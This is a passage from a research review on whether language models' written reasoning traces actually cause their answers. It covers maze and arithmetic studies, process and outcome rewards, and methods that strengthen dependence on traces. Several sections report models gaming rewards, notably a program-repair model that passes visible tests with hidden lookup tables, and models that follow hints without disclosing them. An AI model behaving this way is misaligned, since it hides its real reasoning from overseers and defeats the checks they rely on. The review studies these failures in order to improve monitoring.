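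With random walls, the correct-trace model's accuracy on its own kind of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The main new fault was closing cells that were not on the open list, which was the first error in 18% of responses before this training and 40% after. The reward did not penalise such omissions. But a trace that leaves out some bookkeeping can still contain the cells on the path, so the fall in validity does not show that the model stopped using its traces.

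### A pretrained model gives a different picture

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* operations written as English sentences. They consider the results largely consistent with the others, but these results support a different conclusion about swapped traces. The model solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes when trained without traces, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped ones. On depth-first mazes, it solved 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%, respectively.

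Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five kinds of maze, and swapped traces did worse than no traces on four. Once the model could learn the task from answers alone, irrelevant traces no longer helped, while correct ones still did on most kinds of maze. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the model's pretraining data may have included similar mazes. This would explain the high score without traces, but not the 21-point advantage of correct traces on depth-first mazes.

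### Arithmetic problems with checkable steps

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a study that shares two authors with the maze study, tested the same idea on synthetic word problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the intestine), and each salt marsh has three more manatees than that. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs there are in each marsh. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so the reference trace is

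w = 18, A = 3 + w = 21, Q = A = 21, m = Q + w = 16, z = A × m = 14.

A program checks that the trace defines every symbol before using it, that each step uses the right inputs, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the last step gives the requested quantity. If the fourth step used A instead of Q, the trace would be invalid even though A and Q both equal 21.

Puduppully and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models (124 million parameters) on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. This is similar to running the gradient-descent student for more steps than it was trained on. They used correct traces, swapped traces, and traces whose first part had its tokens randomly shuffled. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

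| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences jumbled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% jumbled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% jumbled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

A model that always answered 0 would get about 15%, because a zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes the final answer 0. On long problems, the models with swapped traces or no traces did little better. Correct traces raised accuracy at 20 operations from 18% to 83%.

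The swapped-trace model solved 82% of problems within the training range, a result Puduppully and colleagues emphasise, but the model without traces solved 88%, so the swapped traces did not improve accuracy. Most of these problems were short, and both models solved nearly all those with up to four operations.

The jumbled traces show how much a strict validity check can miss. No trace from these models passed, because one unreadable block invalidates the whole trace. But jumbling the first 10% of a 15-operation trace affects only one or two steps, which the model can easily compute without writing them down. The remaining steps are still readable. In one example, the first readable step is T = B = 13, although the step that defines B is jumbled. The model must have got the 13 from the jumbled text, its hidden states or both.

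### Right answers after invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues' main result is about the model trained only on correct traces. The first three columns of figures come from their paper, and the last two follow from their counts.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid trace | Invalid traces among correct answers | Accuracy after a valid trace | Accuracy after an invalid trace |
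|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 41% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% | 96% | 32% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% | 94% | 32% |

As problems got longer, a correct answer became weaker evidence of a valid trace. But the relation between the trace and the answer hardly changed between 20 and 23 operations. A valid trace was still followed by a correct answer more than nine times in ten, and an invalid one about a third of the time. The share of correct answers with invalid traces rose mainly because the model wrote many more invalid traces. (At 15 operations, only 49 of the 4,096 traces were invalid, so the 41% is imprecise.)

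It is tempting to infer that a model did not use an invalid trace if its answer was right. The errors themselves show why this does not follow. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces, and 377 of these traces failed because a step used the wrong inputs:

- In 234 of them, the mistake did not change the value. In a similar case at another length, a step should have added 7 to the number of an owl's organs but added it to the number of its cells, and both were 0.
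- In 119, the trace later multiplied the wrong value by zero.
- In 20, the wrong value affected later steps but led to the right answer anyway, for instance because it cancelled out.
- In 4, the trace never used the wrong value again.

In all 377 cases, a model that calculated its answer entirely from the written steps would have got it right. These traces are invalid derivations, but they provide no evidence that the model bypassed them. Of the other 373 invalid traces, 352 did not parse, and some of these had equally harmless faults. In one, the model wrote an undefined capital U instead of a lowercase u in a problem where every quantity was 0.

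A model can also write a valid step that it doesn't use to reach its answer. Zhu and colleagues found that their model took a shortcut when multiplying by 1. For 7967 × 1000, it wrote out each digit and carry correctly. But when the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9, the next digit changed while the product stayed the same, so the model had apparently copied 7967 from the question. In the maze study, 8% of the Wilson model's responses contained a search with no procedural errors but then gave a different path from the one the search had found. Some of these may be copying mistakes, but the search did not determine the path the model gave.

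Editing the trace tests more directly whether the model uses it. In the manatee problem, changing Q from 21 to 20 should change m to 15 and the answer to 16. Neither the maze study nor the word-problem study made such edits, and Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure whether traces reflect the computation behind the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts hints into the traces of larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, and finds that the traces affect the outputs but the models do not acknowledge this.

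### Why swapped traces helped in only one study

The studies differ most clearly in how well the models did without traces. The small maze model solved only 10% of Wilson mazes, so anything that made training easier could help a lot. The word-problem model already solved nearly all short problems, and the pretrained maze model solved nearly all Wilson mazes. Swapped traces did not help either model on those problems.

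The swapped traces also preserved more in the mazes than in the word problems. Every maze uses the same grid, so a search of another maze still contains real coordinates, neighbouring cells and distances. In the word problems, a swapped trace refers to things that are not in the question, so it is close to filler. When asked about the bones of a shark, the model wrote about canned peas and canned broth before giving the right answer, and it wrote almost the same trace for a question about newts.

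The form of the answer may also matter. When the answer is a path, the model writes it as a series of moves and can use each move to work out the next. The answer to a word problem is one number, so the model has to do all the earlier work in the trace or in hidden states.

Finally, the two studies tested different kinds of departure from the training data. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the unfamiliar mazes had a different structure within the same grid, while the harder word problems needed more operations. Extra width should help least, and stored results most, with long chains of dependent operations. Puduppully and colleagues note that filler tokens in earlier work also worked on a task that could be done in parallel but did not seem to replace ordinary step-by-step traces. Valmeekam and colleagues report results on longer searches only for a model trained on correct traces,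 so it is unknown whether swapped traces would fail there too.

### Whether to call these traces reasoning

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue against calling a model's intermediate tokens "reasoning" or "thinking" traces. They accept that the tokens help the model and that some passages may make sense to a reader, but they object to treating the text as a guide to how the model reached its answer or whether the answer is right. They suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely and need not mean anything to a person.

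Besides the maze results, they cite question-answering experiments by Bhambri and colleagues, in which models fine-tuned on incorrect traces with correct answers outperformed models fine-tuned on correct traces. They also cite a study in which seeing a trace made people more likely to accept wrong answers. A trace's length can also be a poor guide to a problem's difficulty. A maze model given 100 empty grids, where the search is trivial, solved only five and often kept writing until it ran out of space.

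Features that look like planning can come from the training data. Ye and colleagues, who created the word problems, had taken their models' short solutions as evidence that the models work out in advance which quantities they need. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem. On problems with 15 operations, only 40% of its traces had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the standard model. They also gave the standard model the same text with a question about an earlier quantity. In problems with many irrelevant statements, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%, and most of these steps were part of solving the original question. The other 90% or so had no unnecessary steps, so the model usually adapted to the new question.

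Some of the other evidence against the term is weaker than it appears. *Shape of Thought* (2025) shows that training on model-written traces with wrong final answers can work better than training on human-written traces, but a trace with a wrong answer may consist mostly of sound steps. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) finds that models still reach 83% accuracy when given traces with all the words removed and the lines in arbitrary order. Those traces still contained the numbers and the explicit answer, so the test shows what a model can extract from a finished trace rather than what it needs to produce one.

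The swapped-trace models prove that a model can write a fluent search unrelated to its answer. They cannot show that models trained on correct traces do the same, because swapping removes the information that would make a trace useful. For the word-problem model, the evidence favours calling the trace reasoning, at least on long problems. Without a trace, the model's accuracy falls almost to that of always answering 0, and an invalid step makes a wrong answer much more likely. "Reasoning" here means that the model uses the written values to reach its answer, even though they may not form a valid derivation.

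## Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

In reinforcement learning, a model has no traces to copy. Training instead makes its own high-scoring solutions more likely. If the score covers only the final answer, a solution with unsound steps can score as high as one with sound steps. Scoring the steps favours those the grader accepts, whether or not the model uses them. Most experiments on these rewards have measured how good the written steps are, and only a few have tested whether the answer depends on them.

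### Right answers with wrong steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. They measured the final-answer error, which is the share of problems the model gets wrong, and the trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose written solution contains a mistake. Human raters judged 200 solutions per model to measure the trace error.

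For process feedback, the researchers trained one model to reproduce the human-written solutions in GSM8K. For outcome feedback, a second model generated 96 solutions to each problem, a program kept those with the right answer, and the model was trained on them before the next round. This model was given only five human-written solutions, in its prompt.

At test time, each model again generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote on the answer or a reward model selected the final one. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution will end in the right answer, while a process reward model learns from human labels to predict whether the steps so far are correct.

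| Training | Choice of solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Final-answer errors were similar for the two kinds of training, but trace errors were much higher without human-written solutions. The raters often disagreed, so the trace error rates are imprecise. The 3.5% in the last row would be 0.5% if both raters had to find a mistake and 6.5% if one was enough.

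In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model trained on final answers correctly computed 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but justified the second step by writing "there are 2 days in a day". The raters counted this as a trace error, though the model may still have used the written 6 to get 12.

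Although the outcome reward model was trained on final-answer labels, its predictions agreed with them only 77% of the time, compared with 85% for the human step labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. When they used this reward model's scores to train the model that had been given only five human-written solutions, its trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may not carry over to other subjects, because in mathematics wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

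All these comparisons tested only whether the steps were correct. Uesato and colleagues caution that a written trace may not represent the model's internal reasoning.

### Choosing among finished solutions

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more step labels. People marked steps as positive, negative or neutral in model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. The training set contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers trained a process reward model based on GPT-4 to predict the labels, and scored each solution by multiplying the model's probabilities that each step was correct. A three-step solution with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 would score 0.56.

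Lightman and colleagues generated many solutions to each of 500 test problems and picked the one their process reward model scored highest. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, this method was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

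The two large reward models were trained on different solutions, so this comparison was not entirely fair. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model instead of humans to label them. Step labels still led to better choices than labels for whole solutions. The step labels stopped at the first mistake, so their only advantage was showing where it was.

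However, a single fixed model, the generator, wrote all the solutions at each scale, and Lightman and colleagues did not train it on the reward model's scores. Their result is therefore not evidence about the generator's internals. If Networks A and B each wrote out 48, 360 and 408, the reward model would give both solutions the same score, and choosing one would not change the network that wrote it.

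OpenAI announced the work in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which states that process supervision directly teaches a model to write reasoning that people approve of. That claim is part of the safety case for rewarding steps, but it is about training a generator on step rewards, which this experiment did not do.

### Measuring dependence and checkability

Developers now commonly train reasoning models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer and sets the reward. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to study how RLVR affects written traces.

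The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), tests whether the answer changes when the trace is shorter. Suppose a trace has T tokens. Let pₖ be the probability of the model's final answer when it has to answer after only the first k tokens, and let p_T be the probability after the whole trace. Then

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. It is the average of their KL divergences from their midpoint and ranges from 0 to about 0.69.

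A simplified example is the trace "12 × 4 = 48, 12 × 30 = 360, 48 + 360 = 408", cut only after whole steps. If a model gives 408 a probability of 5% after the first step, 60% after the second and 95% after the third, the three divergences are 0.49, 0.10 and 0, and CIR is 0.20. If the probability is 95% from the start, CIR is 0.

The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether another model can get the answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace to get a shortened trace t′. A verifier, GPT-4o-mini, then answers once with the question q and t′, and once with only t′:

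SR = 1 if answer(q, t′) = answer(t′), and 0 otherwise.

The trace in the example would score 1, because "48 + 360" is enough to get 408. A trace that only describes the plan, such as "split the second number, multiply each part and add", would probably score 0, because the verifier would need the question to get 408.

CIR shows whether the answer depends on having the trace but not which values in the trace matter, so it tests a weak form of use. SR tests whether someone else could follow the trace. Neither measure requires the steps to be correct.

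### What RLVR did on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained four models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles with automatic checkers. They trained each model separately on each task, with 20,000 examples. The main results are for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Tasks that started with low scores tended to end with low ones. In an extreme case, Llama's trace for the number puzzle futoshiki became "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt's format instructions.

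Models may have had little reason to use their traces on many of these tasks. To check this, Yu and colleagues repeated the training with a prompt that required an immediate answer. Models trained to reason were on average 5.3 points less accurate than those trained to answer directly on tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, and 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. This comparison is better evidence than a low CIR alone, because it shows that a model could learn the first group of tasks about as well without writing any steps.

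On the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The accuracy gain was 45 points, so 50 points is not a sharp threshold. Outcome supervision can thus make a model depend more on its trace when the task is hard to do without one.

The trace that Yu and colleagues print from this experiment also shows that the two measures are weak evidence of correctness. The problem is to find the area of the region above y = |x| and below y = 3 − |x|, which is a square of area 4.5. The trained model described a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area. A verifier could easily follow these steps to the right answer, although they describe the wrong shape.

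Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied a model's hidden states during this kind of training. They used 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, whose first-try accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3% between the first and the last. At each checkpoint, they inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions, such as adding 3 to a number, and trained probes to detect the errors from hidden states at a later step that depended on the altered one. When the error was an added 3, the probes rated a corrupted solution as more likely to contain an error than a clean one 80% to 84% of the time at every checkpoint. Another probe distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 93% at the final answer, but did hardly better than chance at the reasoning steps.

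Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed the model's output but not its representation of arithmetic errors. The probes support this only for what the model encodes, because they don't test what it uses. The first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so the study would miss any earlier change. Accuracy also rose by only 3.3 points, so there was little improvement to explain.

### Two ways to raise the scores

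Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they chose eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write step-by-step solutions. They trained the Qwen model to reproduce these traces without the answers, and then applied RLVR as before. These are the approximate scores at the end:

| Traces from o3-mini | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
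| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without these traces and reached roughly 50% to 63% with larger numbers of them. The traces may have taught the model a method it could carry out in writing but not in its hidden states. If so, the higher CIR and the higher accuracy would have the same cause.

The second remedy needs no expert traces. It adds one of the two measures to the reward:

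reward = score for the answer + α × SR, or reward = score for the answer + β × CIR.

To save computation, Yu and colleagues estimated CIR from ten cuts per trace. When they set α = 1 or β = 1, the corresponding measure rose, the other generally rose too, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. Three more runs with a weight of 0.8 on CIR also ended with similar accuracy, although ordinary RLVR learned faster at first. Both remedies leave the policy update unchanged, whereas other methods restrict it.

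Rewarding a measure can also teach a model to raise it in unintended ways. Because a model could raise SR by copying the question into its trace, Yu and colleagues also computed a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question. This version rose too, so copying does not explain the whole gain.

They do not report a similar check for CIR. In one of their example traces, the CIR-rewarded model answers a question about the fewest swaps needed to make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. It lists 39 numbers, nearly all with three digits, without deriving any of them, and gives 557 as the answer. Nothing in the question makes 557 likely, so a trace like this could score high on CIR because its content is arbitrary.

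### What cutting a trace short can miss

A model can rely on its trace and still have a low CIR. If it finds the answer in the first tenth of its trace and spends the rest checking it, its CIR cannot exceed 0.07, however much it relied on that first tenth. Checking after an early answer is probably not the main reason for the low scores in Yu and colleagues' experiments, because short traces tended to have lower CIR than long ones.

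A model may also have two ways to reach its answer and use one when the other is missing. *Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that look at a photograph, write a trace about its quality and then score it. On one set of images, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model's scores had a correlation of 0.60 with human ratings. Replacing the trace with meaningless filler of the same length gave a correlation of 0.65, which suggests that the model did not need the trace. But when the researchers inserted a trace about a different photograph, the correlation fell to 0.05. The model followed a trace when it had one and otherwise judged from the image.

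After RLVR on images of the same kind, the model's correlation was 0.89 when given its own traces and 0.81 when given traces about other photographs, so it had become much less dependent on what it wrote. A 32-billion-parameter model remained more dependent, and its correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.39 when given the wrong traces.

Yet the trained 7-billion-parameter model also wrote more useful traces. When the untrained model received them, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. RLVR improved the traces but made the model rely on them less, so better traces are not evidence that a model uses them more.

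A high CIR can also be misleading, because cutting a trace removes computation as well as content. The maze models that Valmeekam and colleagues trained on swapped traces may have used the extra tokens for hidden computation. If so, shortening those traces would change the answers, even though nothing in the traces described the maze in the question.

CIR also gives one number for a whole trace. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) instead tests individual steps by slightly changing the numbers in a step or in the text around it. It calls steps that have little effect on the model's answer "decorative".

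### Changing one number in a sum

Researchers at Brown University used edits of this kind to ask whether a model's reasoning causes its answer or only justifies it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers. They put the traces for 256 problems into the same wording. For 111 + 435, the main part was

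111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546.

If they changed the second 511 to 611, a model that used this number would write 641 next. Each edit had a specific expected result, so the experiment could test whether the model used the number, not just whether it wrote correct ones. Across five kinds of step, the model wrote the predicted number 39.3% of the time on average. When it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered number about half the time and wrote the original one otherwise.

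These figures greatly understate how much the model depended on the text, because the trace contains each intermediate sum twice. Changing only the first 511 to 611 led the model to write 641 in 9.4% of cases, and changing only the second did so in 21.1%. When Kang and colleagues changed both, the model wrote 641 every time, even though 111 + 400 is 511. Similarly, changing only the last written copy of the sum had no effect on the final answer given to the user, but changing the last two copies together changed that answer 99.2% of the time.

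Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane had concluded that editing text overstates a model's dependence on its steps. Here, editing one copy of a number understated it.

The edit also changed which earlier tokens the model attended to. Kang and colleagues repeated the edit to the second 511 while forcing the model to use attention patterns from unedited problems. The model then wrote the predicted number in 73.3% of cases, up from 21.1%. With attention patterns from other edited problems, the rate was 14.7%, so holding attention fixed was not enough to cause the rise. An unexpected number apparently makes the model draw on other parts of the text, so a researcher who edits a step may be measuring a backup route.

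In another experiment, the model could continue freely after an edit, and Kang and colleagues labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. In 44, the model openly corrected the error, and in 2 it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In 6, it added an unnecessary step that brought it back to the right answer. In the remaining 8, it calculated with the wrong number but still gave the right answer. They count the last two groups, 14 in all, as justifications of an answer the model already had.

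They conclude that the traces partly cause the answer and partly justify it. The evidence supports both claims for easy sums, which the model may be able to do without writing anything. But the study examined a finished model, so it can't show whether RLVR or some other part of training produced this mixture.

### Rewards for claims that a program can check

A developer who wants better steps can reward them directly, but it is risky to grade them with a process reward model, which is trained to predict whether a step is correct. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model in training can exploit the grader's flaws and raise its scores without reasoning better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts these learned graders with programs that check whether a step is correct.

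Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, call their version of programmed checking verifiable process supervision. Their main task was to find the best move in a chess position. They first trained models on 10,000 artificial traces with a fixed format, so that a program could find each claim in the text. These claims covered captures, checks, the chance of winning after each candidate move and the likely continuation. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the reward was

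R = R_format + R_accuracy + λ Σₖ wₖrₖ,

where rₖ, between 0 and 1, is the score for one kind of claim and wₖ is its weight. The program compared most claims with the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. If a model's stated chance of winning was within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's estimate, it got full credit. The credit fell steadily to zero at a difference of 10 points, so an error of 5 points earned about half. The weights shifted during training toward the kinds of claim with the most room for improvement.

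| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in chance of winning | Chosen move has the highest stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, artificial traces only | 21.2% | 31 points | 96.1% |
| Then rewards for moves | 53.4% | 45 points | 72.1% |
| Then rewards for moves and claims | 53.6% | 22 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, artificial traces only | 21.5% | 35 points | 97.8% |
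| Then rewards for moves | 54.1% | 73 points | 31.2% |
| Then rewards for moves and claims | 54.5% | 29 points | 98.5% |

Rewarding only the moves made the moves much better but increased the error in the claims. Some of that increase may come from missing claims, each of which Kim and colleagues counted as an error of 100 points. By the end of training, the Llama model usually chose a move that its own analysis did not rate highest. Rewarding the claims as well made them more accurate than they were before reinforcement learning, without reducing the accuracy of the moves.

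On GSM8K, a much smaller Qwen model showed a similar pattern. After the same initial training on formatted traces, rewards for answers alone produced 76.0% accuracy and 65.8% correct written equations. Adding rewards for the arithmetic and for agreement between the trace and the answer raised the share of correct equations to 90.5% but left accuracy almost the same, at 76.3%.

Kim and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to grade the chess traces. A stronger model, GPT-4o, later rated the resulting reasoning 2.2 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the version with programmed checks. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini's grades often wrote as if thinking out loud, and Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini wrongly scored this style as careful analysis.

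These experiments tested whether the claims were correct and whether they agreed with the answer, but not whether the model used them. A model could pick its move first and then state the highest chance of winning for that move. It would always pass the consistency check, and if it had also learned to estimate the chances accurately, it would earn the full reward for those claims.

The accuracy figures are mild evidence that the models made little use of the claims. If the chess models chose moves by comparing their stated chances of winning, reducing the average error in those chances from 45 points to 22, or from 73 to 29, should have noticeably improved their choices, but the share of best moves rose by less than half a point. But the other claims may matter more, or the remaining errors may be too large for the stated chances to help. A direct test would be to edit the stated chances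 so that a different candidate move has the highest chance, and check whether the model then chooses that move.

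## Restricting training so that the answer depends on the written steps

A developer can also keep the reward for final answers and change how the model learns from it. GRPO updates the model to make its higher-scoring solutions more likely. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) change only this update, aiming to strengthen the route from the written trace to the answer without strengthening the route that skips the trace.

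### Two paths and three requirements

Let P be the prompt, C the written trace and A the answer. Information in the prompt can reach the answer through the trace (P → C → A) or directly (P → A), because the model can still attend to the prompt while it writes its answer. For example, a wrong hint in the prompt can change the answer without showing up in the trace.

Jia and colleagues require a faithful trace to be sufficient, complete and necessary. It is sufficient if it determines the answer, so that the uncertainty H(A | C) is low. It is complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the trace is known. This is written I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The trace is necessary if changing it changes the answer. If Network B wrote out 48 and 360 but computed 408 from 340 + 68, its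 trace would be sufficient but not necessary.

Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by showing the trace to a separate model and computing the entropy of that model's answer. If the model gives 408 a probability of 95% and 418 a probability of 5%, the entropy is 0.20. If the trace leaves a hundred answers equally likely, the entropy is 4.6.

For the other two properties, they hide part of the text while the model answers and measure how far its answer probabilities move:

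- completeness: KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) ), which should be low
- necessity: KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) ), which should be high

They also have a gradient-based version. Let gₜ be the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the vector for token t, which measures how much a small change to that vector would affect the loss. The prompt's share of the total, Σ_P gₜ / Σ gₜ, should be low, and the trace's share, Σ_C gₜ / Σ gₜ, should be high. These shares depend on length. Leaving aside the answer's own tokens, if every token had the same gradient size, lengthening a trace from 50 to 150 tokens after a 50-token prompt would raise its share from 50% to 75%.

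### Checking the measures on two models

Jia and colleagues tested the measures on hard science questions with hints, using only cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%.

The entropy and gradient measures also rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the KL measure of necessity ranked the two models in the wrong order. Qwen3-8B may have reached its answer another way when its trace was hidden. The KL measure of completeness behaved erratically when a model was almost certain of its answer, which is common after reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradient shares.

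This is weak validation because, with only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of getting the order right.

### Four ways to restrict the update

All four interventions act when the training program runs the model over its own solutions again to compute the gradient. They leave the sampled solutions and their rewards unchanged.

The attention mask prevents answer tokens from attending to the prompt during this second run, so the update cannot reward the model for reading the answer directly from the prompt. This creates a mismatch, because the model could see the prompt when it wrote the answer. The mask also rules out the fast attention software developers normally use to avoid storing the full table of attention weights. For a text of 10,000 tokens, that table has 100 million entries for every attention head in every layer.

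The gradient-only mask avoids the mismatch. The model still has access to the prompt when it computes its answer, but no gradient passes back through the connections from the answer to the prompt. This takes as much compute as the attention mask.

A model uses the same weights to process every token, and normally every position contributes to the weight update. With trace-only gradients, only the trace positions contribute directly. The error in the answer can still flow back to them, so the model learns to form hidden states there that support the right answer. This method works with fast attention, and its extra compute and memory grow linearly with the text's length.

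The last method, FACT, makes the prompt less reliable instead of blocking a path. It finds the small change to the prompt's internal representation that most increases the loss, applies it, and trains the model on the result. This takes an extra partial pass through the network but little memory.

None of the four rules out every shortcut. The hidden states at the trace positions depend on the prompt as well as the written words. A model could compute 340 + 68 there while writing 48 and 360, then take the answer from those hidden states without attending to the prompt.

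### Hints that are right three times in four

A restricted update could make a model use a shortcut less, disclose it more often, or depend more on its written steps. Jia and colleagues' three experiments show that these outcomes can occur separately.

The first experiment trained Gemma3-1B on multiplication and division problems with a hint giving a Stanford professor's supposed guess at the answer. The hint was right 75% of the time, so a model could score 75% by copying it. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy ended near that level. The model followed wrong hints more and more often, but its traces seldom contained the hinted number.

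All four interventions substantially raised the share of traces that contained the hinted number. That share is a loose measure of disclosure, because when the hint is right, a trace that works out the answer contains the number anyway. Most of the restricted models also levelled off near 75%, but the one trained with trace-only gradients was much more accurate than the others when the hint was wrong. It apparently relied less on the shortcut as well as showing it more.

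To test dependence on the trace, Jia and colleagues changed the hinted number either in the prompt or in the trace and measured how far the answer probabilities moved. They combined the two shifts into one score,

(KL_trace − KL_prompt) / (KL_trace + KL_prompt).

If changing the trace produced a shift of 0.3 and changing the prompt produced a shift of 0.1, the score would be 0.5. With ordinary training, the score became increasingly negative, meaning that the prompt had come to matter more than the trace. The score stayed near or above zero with the two masks and with trace-only gradients, while FACT helped less consistently. These results are better evidence than the gradient shares because they come from actual changes to the text, but they don't show whether the answer moved to the value that the altered trace implied.

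### A shortcut that stayed and became visible

In the second experiment, Gemma3-4B had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded only for passing tests it could see. It could pass them by fixing the program or by writing a lookup table of the expected outputs. The interventions did not stop the model from cheating with lookup tables. Under every method, these tables became more common, the share of visible tests passed rose to nearly 100%, and the share of hidden tests passed levelled off at about 32%.

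After ordinary training or training with the gradient-only mask, the model almost never mentioned the lookup table in its trace. The attention mask, FACT and trace-only gradients all made it mention the table much more often. Trace-only gradients did this most consistently, and a language model acting as judge found that the model trained this way disclosed nearly all its lookup tables. The same three methods reduced the prompt's share of the gradient. A repeat with a 12-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

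In the printed example, the restricted models wrote the whole lookup table in the trace and then again in the answer, so they used the trace to draft their code. This may explain the result, because copying from a draft would increase disclosure, sufficiency and dependence together. The draft gives a monitor something definite to find, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at that draft.

In the third experiment, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without hints on DAPO-Math, a collection of mathematics problems, using either ordinary updates or trace-only gradients. They did not use the two masks, which were impractical because the traces could run to 10,000 tokens. After training, they added wrong hints to 1,000 other problems.

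Both models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints at similar rates. Among answers that followed a hint, disclosure declined over ordinary training, while with trace-only gradients about 90% of the traces eventually showed the hint's influence at least implicitly. The trace's share of the gradient also rose. This is the strongest of the three results for oversight, since the model had never trained on hints and the reward could not have taught it to mention them. It also shows that a model can depend more on its trace and remain just as easy to mislead.

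### Closing the path when the model is used

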